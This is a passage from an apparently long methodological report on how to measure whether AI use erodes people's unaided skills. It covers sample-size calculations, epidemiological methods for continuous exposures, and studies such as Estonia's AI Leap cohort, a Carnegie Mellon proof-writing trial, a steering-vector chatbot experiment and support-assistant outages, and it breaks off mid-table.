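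### Estonia's student cohort

The largest cohort now under study is in Estonia, where the national AI Leap programme gives AI tools to schools. The programme was due to start with 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 in September 2025, and to add vocational schools and new tenth-graders a year later (Estonian Ministry of Education and Research, *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*). In practice, nine pilot schools were using ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for education, by December 2025, and all schools were due to get access in January (Olson, 2025, *AI can help your kids do more than cheat at tests*).

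Researchers from the University of Tartu and Stanford are working with OpenAI to follow nearly 20,000 of these students, aged 16 to 18, for several months. They use the chat graders and standardized tests from the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite. The Tartu team, led by computer scientist Jaan Aru, also examines anonymized chats to see how often the chatbot gives students an answer and how often it prompts them to think. Aru hopes to see fewer requests such as "just give me the answer" as the chatbot changes.

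OpenAI describes the research as a randomized controlled trial but does not say what the control group receives. Vocational students were due to get access a year after the first group, so they could serve as another comparison group. But they take different courses, so their scores might have followed a different trend even if neither group had access.

A more basic difficulty is that many students had started to use AI before the baseline tests. Ivo Visak, who heads AI Leap, told Olson that teachers had noticed changes in students' writing as ChatGPT spread, well before the programme began. Researchers can still use random assignment to measure the effect of providing this particular tool in schools, but they can't use it to measure the skills that students had before they first used a chatbot. Some students may also switch to another chatbot if the school's version asks too many questions.

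Companies and founders provide half of AI Leap's funding and the education ministry provides the rest, according to slides by Visak (2026). The slides assign impact studies to universities but don't show who funds the studies. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Leap Estonia* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini as partners. OpenAI is the most closely involved in the research because it supplies the chatbot and helped design the measures. Publishing the analysis plan before the results would make it harder for any partner to influence which outcomes get attention.

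No results from the cohort have appeared. OpenAI's back-to-school newsletter *A consequential moment for AI and education* mentions that Tartu researchers presented their study of AI and cognition over time at an OpenAI event, but gives no findings.

### How many people a cohort needs

The number of people a cohort needs depends mainly on the smallest loss it should be able to detect. For two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number in each:

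n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the loss in SD, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. For a loss of 0.05 SD, n is about 6,300. Because d is squared, halving the loss quadruples the number of people needed.

A baseline test reduces the required sample size, n, because earlier scores partly predict later ones. If the correlation between the two scores is r, adjusting for the baseline multiplies n by 1 − r². When r is 0.7, this factor is 0.51 and n falls to about 3,200. Difference-in-differences subtracts the baseline score from the later one and multiplies n by 2(1 − r). For the same r, this factor is 0.6 and n falls to about 3,800. If r is below 0.5, subtracting the baseline adds more noise than it removes.

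To allow for dropout, the team divides n by the share of people it expects to keep. With 30% dropout, that share is 0.7.

| Loss to detect | No baseline test | Adjusted for baseline (r = 0.7) | Adjusted, enrolment with 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 200 | 290 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 800 | 1,140 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 3,200 | 4,600 |

Enrolling more people restores the precision lost to dropout, but it does not correct the bias that arises if those who leave have lost more skill than those who stay.

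These figures also assume that each person joins a group independently. If a whole school or office gets AI together, each person adds less information because people in the same school or office resemble each other. Analysts then multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people tested in each school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 50 students per school and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, which raises the required sample from 3,200 to about 11,000 people per group.

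For Estonia, this makes the method of assignment important. Suppose that researchers split 20,000 students evenly, lose 30% of them, and have baseline scores with a correlation of 0.7. If they assigned students individually, they could detect a loss of about 0.03 SD. If they assigned whole schools, with the multiplier above, they could detect about 0.06 SD. (The split, dropout and correlations are assumptions, not reported features of the study.)

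Most experiments on AI and learning are far too small to detect losses of this size. Contractor and Reyes summarize one by Franco and colleagues, in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto with ChatGPT, with ChatGPT and written guidance, or without AI. Students with unrestricted ChatGPT scored 0.04 SD higher than the control group on an unaided exam. If the three groups were of equal size, the margin of error would be about 0.2 SD, so the result is consistent with anything from a loss of 0.15 SD to a gain of 0.2 SD and is too imprecise to confirm or rule out a loss of 0.05 SD.

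Long-running studies of education and ageing could follow more people at lower cost. Some of them tested thousands of people before ChatGPT existed, which gives them a baseline that a new cohort can no longer obtain. They would need to add detailed questions about AI use and repeat the original tests under supervision.

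## Analysing exposure that is continuous and varies in amount

The calculation for the 40 offices treated the coding assistant as something programmers either had or lacked. But in an office that has it, one programmer may hand over a tenth of her debugging and another nearly all of it, and both may change their habits every few months. Epidemiologists developed methods for exposures like this to study radon, air pollution and long-term medication. No published study appears to have applied all of these methods to AI and unaided skill, so most of the worked examples here use invented numbers.

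### What a vaccination study relies on

Vaccine researchers often know when a side effect should appear. For example, *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* reports that fever-related convulsions become more likely 5 to 12 days after a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine, and a type of bowel obstruction becomes more likely within 7 days of a rotavirus vaccine. The Korean seizure study compared people with themselves. According to *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases*, this is valid only if the exposure is transient or intermittent and the outcome starts abruptly. Daily AI use is continuous and skill erosion is gradual, so the same comparison would not be valid for studying them.

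| Step of the analysis | Vaccination | Daily AI use | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the clock | Date of the injection | Use builds up with no clear start | Record the dose every month |
| Choose a risk window | Days or weeks, often known in advance | Effects may take months and overlap | Give each past month its own weight |
| Find unexposed time | Most of the year | Few months without AI | Compare larger doses with smaller ones |
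| Treat exposures as equal | Same product, standard dose | Amount, kind of help and model version vary | Estimate a dose-response curve, by version if possible |
| Rule out effects of the outcome on exposure | A side effect can't change a dose already given | Losing skill may lead to more use | Reweight people by how likely their dose was |

Forcing AI use into the vaccine design can even make a harm look like a benefit. Suppose programmers lose 0.005 SD of skill a month from the day they start using an assistant, and an analyst treats the first month as the risk window and the next eleven as unexposed time. The average cumulative loss is 0.005 SD in the window and 0.035 SD afterwards, so the assistant seems to have improved skill by 0.03 SD.

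The heart drug amiodarone can cause an underactive thyroid as late as 39 months after a patient starts it, according to *Prescription Sequence Symmetry Analysis (PSSA) to assess prescribing cascades*. A short window would miss this, but a longer one leaves more time for other things in the patient's life to change.

### The shape of the dose-response curve

The earlier debugging hypothesis was linear, with a loss of 0.1 SD for every additional 25 percentage points of debugging that a programmer hands over. But moderate, regular practice might be enough to keep the skill, in which case it would not decline until programmers handed over more than half of their debugging.

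| Share of debugging handed over | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the curve is a straight line (SD) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Loss if half the practice is enough (SD) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A study that compared only the two extremes would find a loss of 0.4 SD on either curve, but the advice to programmers would differ. Going from 50% to 25% reduces the loss by 0.1 SD on the straight line and not at all on the other curve.

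The shape of the curve also affects how much skill a population loses. If half of all programmers hand over all their work and the other half hand over none, the average loss is 0.2 SD on both curves. If everyone hands over half, the average dose is the same, but the loss is 0.2 SD on the straight line and zero on the other curve. Average use across a company is therefore a poor guide to harm unless the curve is straight.

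To estimate the shape of the relationship between dose and outcome, a team needs people at many doses and a model that can fit a curve. Analysts often use *splines*, curves made of short pieces that join smoothly. *Comparison of Different Modeling Approaches for Prescription Opioid Use* used flexible models because the conventional one assumes that each extra unit of opioid changes the logarithm of the risk by the same amount, which may often be false. For AI, the curve might change direction. If light users mostly ask for explanations and heavy users mostly ask for finished fixes, scores could rise at small doses and fall at large ones. A straight line fitted to such data might be flat, and the team would wrongly conclude that AI use makes no difference.

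### Past use and delayed effects

A test score in December may reflect AI use in November, in March, or throughout the year. *Weighted cumulative exposure* handles this by adding up past doses after multiplying each by a weight for how long ago it occurred:

exposure at time t = w(0)·x(t) + w(1)·x(t−1) + w(2)·x(t−2) + …

Here x(t) is the dose in month t, and w(2), for example, is the weight for a dose two months earlier. *Modeling exposure–lag–response associations with distributed lag non-linear models* (Gasparrini, 2013) explains that a running total is the special case in which all the weights are equal. Using a running total therefore means assuming that a month of heavy use three years ago matters as much as the same amount of use last month.

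Suppose Carla hands over 80% of her debugging for six months and then 20% for six months, while Daniel does the reverse. Both have a running total equal to six months of complete delegation. The weights can make them very different:

| How past use affects skill | Carla (heavy use first) | Daniel (heavy use last) |
|---|---|---|
| All months count equally | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| The effect halves every three months | 1.5 | 3.1 |
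| The effect takes six months to appear, then lasts | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The figures are in weighted months of complete delegation at the end of the twelfth month. Daniel has about twice Carla's exposure if the effect fades, but Carla has four times Daniel's if it is delayed. An analyst who picks the wrong weights will rank people's exposure in the wrong order and may miss a real effect.

Drug researchers increasingly estimate the weights from the data. *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology* (Kelly, Salter and Pratt, 2023) reviewed 17 applications in which researchers did this with splines. Eleven compared the weighted measure with conventional ones such as current use, and the weighted measure fitted the data better in ten. In a study of steroid tablets and serious infections, recent doses mattered most, but doses taken up to two and a half years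 earlier were still associated with infection. By contrast, *Impact of time-varying cumulative bevacizumab exposures on survival* found that doses of a cancer drug had almost no weight after three weeks.

For AI, a team could use the weights to tell whether skill loss is temporary or lasting, which is one of the main open questions. If only the last few days of use carry weight, people will recover soon after they stop, but the loss is lasting if use from a year ago still carries weight. AI use has no equivalent of a drug's half-life to suggest the right time window in advance, so the team would have to try several and report the results for all of them.

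Estimating the weights requires data on people whose use changes over time. If each programmer hands the same share of work to AI every month, early and late use are perfectly correlated, and more data cannot separate their effects. Job changes and long leave create variation, but they can also affect skill in other ways. Kelly and colleagues warn that the estimated weights can be unstable for the most recent doses when the association is weak, and can reflect chance patterns for doses in the distant past, where data are sparse. The standard software handles only the time until an event, such as a fall. Methods exist for continuous outcomes, such as test scores, but the package did not include them when Kelly and colleagues reviewed it.

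New model versions add a difficulty that drug researchers also face when patients switch medicines, and the same package can't handle it either. Ideally each version would have its own doses and weights, but with several releases a year there would soon be too many versions with too little data on each. It would be more practical to group versions by a feature that probably matters, such as how often they supply the whole answer.

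The size and timing of doses can also interact. A simple model multiplies one curve for the amount by another for the delay, which assumes that the dose-response curve has the same shape at every delay. That could easily be wrong for AI, because one day of heavy use might slightly lower a person's score the next day, while it might take months of heavy use to affect their score a year later. Gasparrini replaced the two curves with a single surface over dose and delay, and applied it to radon and lung cancer among uranium miners in Colorado. The surface is more flexible but has many parameters to estimate, with 16 for a model that uses four terms for the dose and four for the delay.

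### When skill affects use

All these methods describe how scores vary with use. They don't show that use caused the variation, because skill can also affect use.

*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) reports that, at the start of the course, 10 of the 24 students in the top quarter by grade said they never used AI for mechanics, compared with 3 of the 22 in the bottom quarter. Fourteen of those 22 already used it every week. As in the Tartu survey of programming students, struggling students may have turned to AI, or heavy use may have displaced practice. Both could be true, in which case a student who falls behind uses more AI, practises less and falls further behind.

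A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. In a group of 1,000 struggling students and 1,000 strong ones, 80% of the struggling students and 20% of the strong ones use AI heavily. Light users later score 50 if they were struggling and 70 if they were strong, and heavy use lowers every student's score by 2 points.

| | Struggling | Strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 800 students, score 48 | 200 students, score 68 | 52 |
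| Light users | 200 students, score 50 | 800 students, score 70 | 66 |

The raw gap is 14 points, seven times the true effect. Most of the gap arises because the heavy users were mainly students who would have scored badly anyway.

*Inverse-probability weighting* removes this distortion by giving more weight to people whose exposure was unusual for someone in their position. *Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies* defines each person's weight as 1 divided by the probability of the exposure they actually had. A struggling heavy user gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a strong heavy user gets 1/0.2 = 5. The 800 struggling heavy users now count as 1,000 people, as do the 200 strong ones, so the heavy users' average becomes (48 + 68)/2 = 58. The same calculation for light users gives (50 + 70)/2 = 60, so the gap is 2 points, which is the true effect.

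The correction works only because the researchers know who was struggling. Without that information, they would give everyone the same weight and the gap would still be 14.

### When earlier use caused some of the struggling

In that simple case, comparing heavy and light users among struggling students, and separately among strong students, would also have given 2 points. This ordinary adjustment fails when people use AI repeatedly, because struggling can then be both a result of earlier use and a cause of later use.

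Suppose a lottery decides which 1,000 of 2,000 students use AI heavily in the autumn. By January, 50% of the heavy users are struggling, compared with 30% of the light users. In the spring, students choose for themselves, and again 80% of those who are struggling and 20% of the others use AI heavily. Final scores are again 50 or 70, minus 2 for heavy use in the spring.

Using AI heavily in both terms lowers the average score by 6 points. Spring use directly accounts for 2 of those points, and the other 4 arise because autumn use moved 20% of students from the 70-point group to the 50-point group.

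| Method | Heavy in both terms | Light in both terms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 52 | 68 | 16 |
| Adjusting for who was struggling in January | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Weighting | 58 | 64 | 6 |

Adjustment removes the 4 points because it compares only students who were in the same state in January, and getting into that state was part of the harm. But leaving out the adjustment is worse. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* calls this a "double bind" and gives antidepressants as an example. Depression affects whether a woman takes them later in pregnancy, and taking them earlier affects how depressed she is.

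Weighting avoids this problem because it uses the January results only to work out how likely each student was to use AI heavily in the spring. As before, a struggling student who used AI heavily gets a weight of 1.25 and a strong one gets 5. The weights make spring use unrelated to the January results, but the heavy autumn users still include more struggling students, so the comparison still includes the harm from autumn use.

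Ordinary adjustment can also create a false association. Some students struggle because of AI use and others because of poor preparation. Among those struggling in January, heavy users are therefore less likely than light users to be poorly prepared. If preparation affects the final score and nobody has measured it, comparing students within this group will make heavy use look better for scores than it is.

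The error can hide an effect completely. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses an invented cohort of 15,000 people in which being exposed twice lowers the risk of an outcome from 66% to 48%. In the raw data, the risk is higher among people exposed both times than among people never exposed (51% against 39%). Ordinary adjustment gives 59% for both groups.

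Real studies have run into similar feedback. Physical activity may prevent disability in old age, but disability also stops people from being active. *Does being physically active prevent future disability in older people?* found that the apparent benefit shrank once the analysis accounted for such changes. In *Chronic Low-Calorie Sweetener Use and Risk of Abdominal Obesity among Older Adults*, past weight could influence both sweetener use and later obesity, so the researchers also used weighting. This would have been harder if they had not measured weight at every visit. A study of AI and skill would need repeated skill tests too, because a single baseline test can't show who began to struggle later.

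### Weights for a continuous dose

A person's weight over many months is the product of their monthly weights, so it can become enormous. If a programmer had a 20% chance of heavy use each month and used AI heavily for twelve months, the weight would be 5¹², or about 244 million. Analysts therefore usually replace the 1 in the numerator of each monthly weight with the probability of that month's use given past use alone. If that probability were 40% each month, the weight would be 2¹², or 4,096. Past use normally predicts later use well, so real weights grow more slowly, but one unusual person can still dominate a study.

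When the dose is a share of work instead of simply heavy or light, the probability of any exact value is effectively zero. Analysts use the height of the probability curve at that value instead:

weight = (height of the curve for everyone) / (height of the curve for people with the same history)

Suppose programmers hand over 40% of their debugging on average, with an SD of 18 percentage points overall and 10 points among people with the same history. Three programmers each hand over 45%. The weight is about 0.5 for the one whose history predicted 45%, about 4 for the one whose history predicted 25%, and about 48 for the one whose history predicted 15%. After weighting, the team can fit a dose-response curve as if the dose were unrelated to the measured history.

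These weights depend heavily on the tails of the curves, which are the hardest part to estimate. If programmers' delegation doesn't follow the bell curve that the calculation assumes, the correct weight could be 10 or 200 instead of 48. Researchers often cap the weights as a precaution. The opioid study recalculated its weights every ten days and capped them at the 95th percentile. Capping makes the result more stable but brings back some of the distortion. In the example of the 2,000 students with the 14-point gap, a cap of 3 would make the weighted gap 7 points instead of 2.

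Capping the weights cannot help if some doses never occur in some groups. If all 1,000 struggling students in that case used AI heavily, the light users would all be strong students and would average 70, while the heavy users would average 58 after weighting. The estimate would be 12 points, and software could report it without any warning. But the data would include no struggling students who used AI lightly, so any answer about how they would do has to come from an assumption.

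Epidemiologists use the term *positivity* for the condition that every dose under study must be possible for people with every history. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways this condition can fail. The failure is structural if the dose could never occur, as when a company bans AI in its security team, and more data won't fix it. The failure is practical if the dose is possible but happens not to occur in a small sample, in which case a larger study may help.

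### What if everyone delegated 20% less?

The simplest way to avoid impossible doses is to study a smaller change, such as everyone delegating 20% less to AI. Estimating the effect of that change requires only that a person who delegates 50% of their work has comparable colleagues who delegate 40%. Estimating what would happen if no one used AI requires data on non-users of every kind, and there may be almost none among struggling students or in some professions.

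A *modified treatment policy* is a hypothetical change in which the new dose depends on the dose the person would otherwise have had. For example, a 20% cut multiplies each dose by 0.8. A cut of 20 percentage points would be impossible for someone who hands over only 10%, so Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting such changes to people whose new dose would still be within the observed range.

For a study with two half-year periods, a team could estimate the effect of a 20% cut as follows:

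1. Fit a model that predicts each programmer's final score from second-half delegation and everything measured earlier, including the mid-year test.
2. Use the model to predict each final score with second-half delegation 20% lower.
3. Fit another model that predicts those predictions from first-half delegation and the baseline measurements.
4. Use it to make new predictions with first-half delegation 20% lower.
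5. Average the new predictions and subtract the actual average score.

Working backwards solves the double bind because step 1 uses the mid-year test to help predict the final score, but step 3 leaves it out, so any harm that passes through the test stays in the estimate. The procedure still assumes that the team has measured everything that affects both delegation and later skill.

On the straight-line curve, if programmers hand over half their debugging to AI on average, a 20% cut would lower that share by 10 percentage points and save 0.04 SD of skill. Detecting an effect that small would take a very large cohort. This estimate also doesn't measure how much skill programmers have lost to AI in total, because that would require comparing current AI use with none. But a 20% cut is closer to something an employer might actually do.

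Shahu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Effects of Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies (LMTPs) on Rates of Change*, extended the method from a final score to the whole course of a decline, which suits skill erosion better. They compare the change since baseline under the hypothetical policy with the change without it. For example, if programmers lose 0.06 SD in a year as things are and would lose 0.05 SD with a 20% cut, the effect on the decline is 0.01 SD. The method gives joint confidence intervals for every test date, so a team can see when the two declines start to differ. Shahu and colleagues used it to study blood pressure and the progression of dementia. Their theory does not cover a strict cap, such as "nobody delegates more than half", because a cap sets many different doses to the same value.

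### Earlier access and heavier use in a mathematics course

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), a study at Carnegie Mellon University, followed 153 undergraduates who were learning to write mathematical proofs. It includes both a randomised comparison and an analysis of how much students chose to use AI. Students could get help from a chatbot or from a feedback tool that required them to submit their own attempt first. The chatbot, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, was instructed to give hints instead of full proofs, though students could press it for more.

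The researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get access after the first midterm exam and the other 78 to get it after the second. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.94). On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for the first midterm, but the difference was not statistically significant (interval from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 higher).

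After the second midterm, all students had access to the chatbot and used it as much as they liked. Each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the third midterm (interval 0.36 to 5.67 points lower). The analysis adjusted for second midterm scores, students' initial confidence and their use of the feedback tool.

The two results measure different things, so one is not a weaker version of the other. The randomised result estimates the effect of a course offering both tools several weeks earlier, whether or not students use them. Sixteen of the 75 early students never used them. Students could also use other AI systems for homework, so the later group was not necessarily working without AI. The lottery made the two groups comparable, but it did not determine how many messages each student sent.

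The result for messages concerns the amount of use, and students who sent different numbers of messages were not comparable. Among students with the same midterm score, those who rated their confidence one point higher on a seven-point scale were expected to send 39% fewer messages. Chen and colleagues adjusted for confidence but measured it only once, near the start. A student who got lost after the second midterm would probably have sent more messages and scored lower on the third, even if the chatbot did no harm. Here the feedback between skill and use happens between two tests, so the data can't show it.

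Adjusting for the second midterm was right for estimating the effect of messages sent after it. It would be wrong for estimating the effect of AI use over the whole course, because earlier use may have lowered some students' scores on that exam. Estimating that effect would require weighting or the backward procedure.

The study also shows that such data provide little information about the shape of the curve. As a check, the researchers fitted a second model based on the logarithm of the message count. The straight-line model implies a loss of 3 points for the first 100 messages and another 3 for the next 100, while the logarithmic model implies a loss of about 7 points for the first 100 and 1 for the next. The association is negative in both, but the heaviest users have the most to gain from cutting back under the straight-line model, whereas nearly all the loss comes with light use under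 the logarithmic one.

The evidence is too weak to support Chen and colleagues' recommendation against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. The randomised comparison combined the chatbot with the feedback tool, and the researchers note that the results for the two tools don't establish that their effects differ. Still, the exam result isn't reassuring. If scores on the second midterm varied about as much as on the first, a drop of 2.47 points is roughly 0.2 SD, the same size as the short-term loss in the larger experiments described earlier.

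### Randomising the dose

The best way to break the feedback is to assign the dose at random, but researchers rarely do this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* distinguishes the interface researchers assign from the thinking people then do for themselves. Among the trials it reviews, three randomised the type of help people got, and none randomised how much of the thinking they did themselves.

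One option is to vary the penalty for asking for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the experiment with logic puzzles, some participants lost 0.1 points per request and others lost 0.18. People made an average of 6.67 requests at the lower penalty and 3.33 at the higher one. From the first test to the final one, speed rose by 1.32 correct objects a minute in the lower-penalty group, 1.66 in the higher-penalty group and 1.95 in the group without AI. This order is consistent with more help leading to less learning. But with 124 people, there was only weak evidence even for the difference between the lower-penalty group and the group without AI, and only weak evidence that the penalty affected the number of requests. In a further analysis, the time people spent working alone before asking for help predicted improvement, while the number of requests did not.

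A much larger trial randomised the AI's behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to AI that tries to form a relationship with them. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. By changing how much they added, they made five versions of one chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The dose was therefore how warm and personal the chatbot was, while the amount of use was meant to be the same for everyone.

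The dose-response curves were not straight. Participants liked the moderately warm version best and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. Comparing only two groups would have missed part of this. At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The share who did so did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions overall, but it varied clearly across the five levels because many participants also said goodbye to the coldest version.

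The effect of warmth on engagement also shrank with repeated use. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A one-day experiment would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect.

In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one session. A month later, the chatbot's warmth had no clear effect on their wish for AI companionship, whereas after four weeks of conversations, warmth raised that wish by about 6 points. Repetition may explain the difference, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. People in the four-week study also answered right after their last conversation, while the others answered a month after their only one. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of accumulated use from that of recent use,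 a distinction the weights in a cumulative model are meant to capture.

None of these outcomes was a skill, but the same design would work for skills. A company could randomly set how often its coding assistant offers a complete fix instead of a hint, at five levels from never to always, and give everyone a supervised debugging test some months later. A trial as large as Kirk and colleagues' could be precise enough, since theirs found no difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions with a margin of error of only 0.05 SD.

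The assigned dose would have to stay the same even when users try to change it. Students at Carnegie Mellon got the chatbot to give them more of a proof by asking repeatedly. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, simulated users asked the AI to change its style mid-conversation. Models given only written style instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. However, users could still switch to another company's chatbot, which the steering vector would not affect.

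## Finding a comparison when almost everyone uses AI

In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose considered what would happen if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers comparing lung cancer patients with healthy people would find that the two groups differed in susceptibility but not in smoking, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Rose also gave the real example of heart disease in the United Kingdom, where deaths were more common in towns with soft drinking water. Nobody could have discovered this by studying Scotland alone, because everyone's water there was soft.

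Researchers could miss an effect of AI in the same way. If every programmer handed the same share of debugging to AI and lost 0.1 SD of skill as a result, the differences between programmers would come from talent and training, and a study comparing individual programmers would find no effect of AI.

But Rose's example requires everyone to smoke the same amount. *The riddle of shiftwork and disturbed chronobiology* reprints figures from Doll and Hill's 1950 study of smoking and lung cancer. Among the male smokers, 26% of the 647 with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the 622 with other diseases, so Doll and Hill could have found the link without any non-smokers. AI use varies too, so researchers can use dose-response methods, but these estimate only the difference between heavier and lighter users. To find a loss that heavy and light users share, researchers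 need people, places or periods with little or no AI.

### People who still don't use AI

Non-users are becoming scarce, at least among students. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds around the world. In the 2025 round, only 14% of students in OECD countries said they never or almost never used AI chatbots for any of the schoolwork tasks in the questionnaire, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

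In most countries, students who didn't use AI for specific tasks, such as drafting text, scored higher in science than those who did. The OECD cautions that this gap may reflect which students adopt AI, and another of its results supports that explanation. Students who used AI weekly "to help me learn" did about as well as non-users with similar family backgrounds, while those who used it twice a month or less did worse. If AI use itself lowered scores, weekly users should have scored lower than occasional users.

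AI also affects people who don't use it, and researchers call these effects *spillovers*. A programmer who never uses an AI assistant still has to review code that colleagues generated with one, and may face deadlines set for people who use AI. A student who avoids chatbots may get less writing practice because the teacher stopped assigning essays that other students would have had AI write.

Spillovers can make the harm look smaller or larger than it is. For example, if 90% of programmers use AI and lose 0.20 SD, and the other 10% lose 0.05 SD through spillovers, comparing the two groups gives a loss of 0.15 SD, but the average loss across all programmers is 0.185 SD. Conversely, if teachers respond to AI by setting more supervised work in class, non-users may learn more than they would without AI, and the comparison will exaggerate the harm.

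Researchers have several alternatives to comparing users with non-users:

| Comparison | What it can estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | The effect of getting a tool some months earlier | Harm that takes longer than those months to appear |
| Group held back from a feature | The effect of that feature | The effect of other AI that the group still uses |
| Randomised break from AI | Skill that returns during the break | Lasting loss |
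| Service outage | What users can do unaided now | What they could do if they had never used AI |
| Ban | The effect of the whole policy | The separate effect of AI |
| Scores from before AI spread | The total change since then | How much of the change AI caused |

### Rollouts and held-back features

In a staggered rollout, some groups get AI earlier than others. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied one among customer-support workers, whose AI assistant suggested replies during chats. Managers decided who got it first and might have favoured particularly weak or strong workers. As a check, the researchers used the date when each worker's team first got access, which is less likely to depend on one person's performance. This raised the estimated benefit from 0.30 to 0.55 extra problems resolved per hour, so estimates can depend heavily on how start dates are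 treated.

Gradual harm is also hard to measure when offices adopt AI at different times. Suppose one office gets an assistant in January and another in July, and skill falls by 0.01 SD a month once an office has it. At the start of July the first office is 0.06 SD behind, which is the correct estimate of six months' harm. Over the next six months both offices lose 0.06 SD, so an analyst who uses the first office as the comparison group for the second will conclude that the assistant did no harm there. Newer statistical methods avoid comparing new users with established ones, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried several of them, most estimated larger benefits than the standard method did. But no method can recover a comparison group once every office has the assistant.

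A company can avoid this by withholding a new feature from a random group of users for a year or more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with an AI assistant for customer-service agents on Alibaba's shopping platform. Customer ratings rose most for the agents who had been rated lowest, and fell for those who had been rated highest. These ratings measure work done with AI available, and the paper leaves long-run learning and deskilling to future research. If the company had kept the groups separate and later tested both without AI, it could have measured the effect on skill.

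### A break from AI

Where almost everyone uses AI, researchers can pay a random group to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI for two weeks, and the control group gave it up for one day. The study was about social life, but the same design could test AI's effect on skills.

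An experiment in which people stop using AI for two weeks would detect only the part of a loss that they recover during the break. If AI use had lowered everyone's skill by 0.20 SD and the break restored 0.05 SD, the experiment would show a difference of 0.05 SD. If the loss were permanent, the experiment would show no difference, just as it would if AI were harmless. A longer break would give people more time to recover, but more of them would drop out or cheat.

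The people who agree to stop may also be those who depend on AI least. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment had to be willing to stop using it for $40 a week, which would exclude anyone who couldn't do their job without it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, a diary study of knowledge workers going without language models, asked participants each day whether there were tasks they could not complete. Its questions could help identify people who depend on AI this much, but the answers can't replace a skill test.

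### What an outage shows

Outages interrupt AI use without anyone having to volunteer. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, often for only some workers. For example, people who logged in after a crash might get no suggestions, while colleagues who had logged in earlier still did. Luck therefore partly determined which workers lost access.

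Workers performed better during outages of the AI assistant than they had before they started using it. The researchers reasoned that workers would have done worse without it if they had merely come to rely on it. The improvement was greater among those who had used the assistant longer and those who had followed its suggestions more closely. *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that they also outperformed people who had never used it.

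This is good evidence that people can learn from AI and retain some of what they learn, but the conditions were favourable. The assistant was trained on the conversations of the most skilled workers, so its suggestions showed novices how experts handled a problem. Workers adopted only 38% of the suggestions on average, so they still got plenty of practice. An average gain could also hide losses among the best workers. With the assistant, the most skilled workers resolved no more problems per hour, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

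An outage reveals what people can do unaided now, but not what they could have done if they had never used AI, because they would have kept gaining experience. Say a worker resolved 2.0 problems an hour before getting the assistant and resolves 2.3 during an outage six months later. This looks like a benefit. But if ordinary practice would have brought the worker to 2.5, using AI has cost 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

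Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure how fast workers improve without AI because some never got the assistant. Those workers went from solving about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5 over eight to ten months, while workers who had AI from the start reached 2.5 in two months. The researchers avoid calling this a learning curve, since the second group might just have been following the AI's suggestions. When everyone uses AI, outages will still show how well people work without it, but there will be no comparison group for measuring how fast they would have improved without it.

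Outages are also harder to use for comparison now than in 2020, when one of the outages in the study took place. If ChatGPT fails today, many people can switch to another chatbot. A researcher would need to check that people hadn't switched or put off their hardest tasks until the service returned.

### The New York and Los Angeles school restrictions

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted students' use of generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. The details below come from *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) for New York and *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale) for Los Angeles.

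| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
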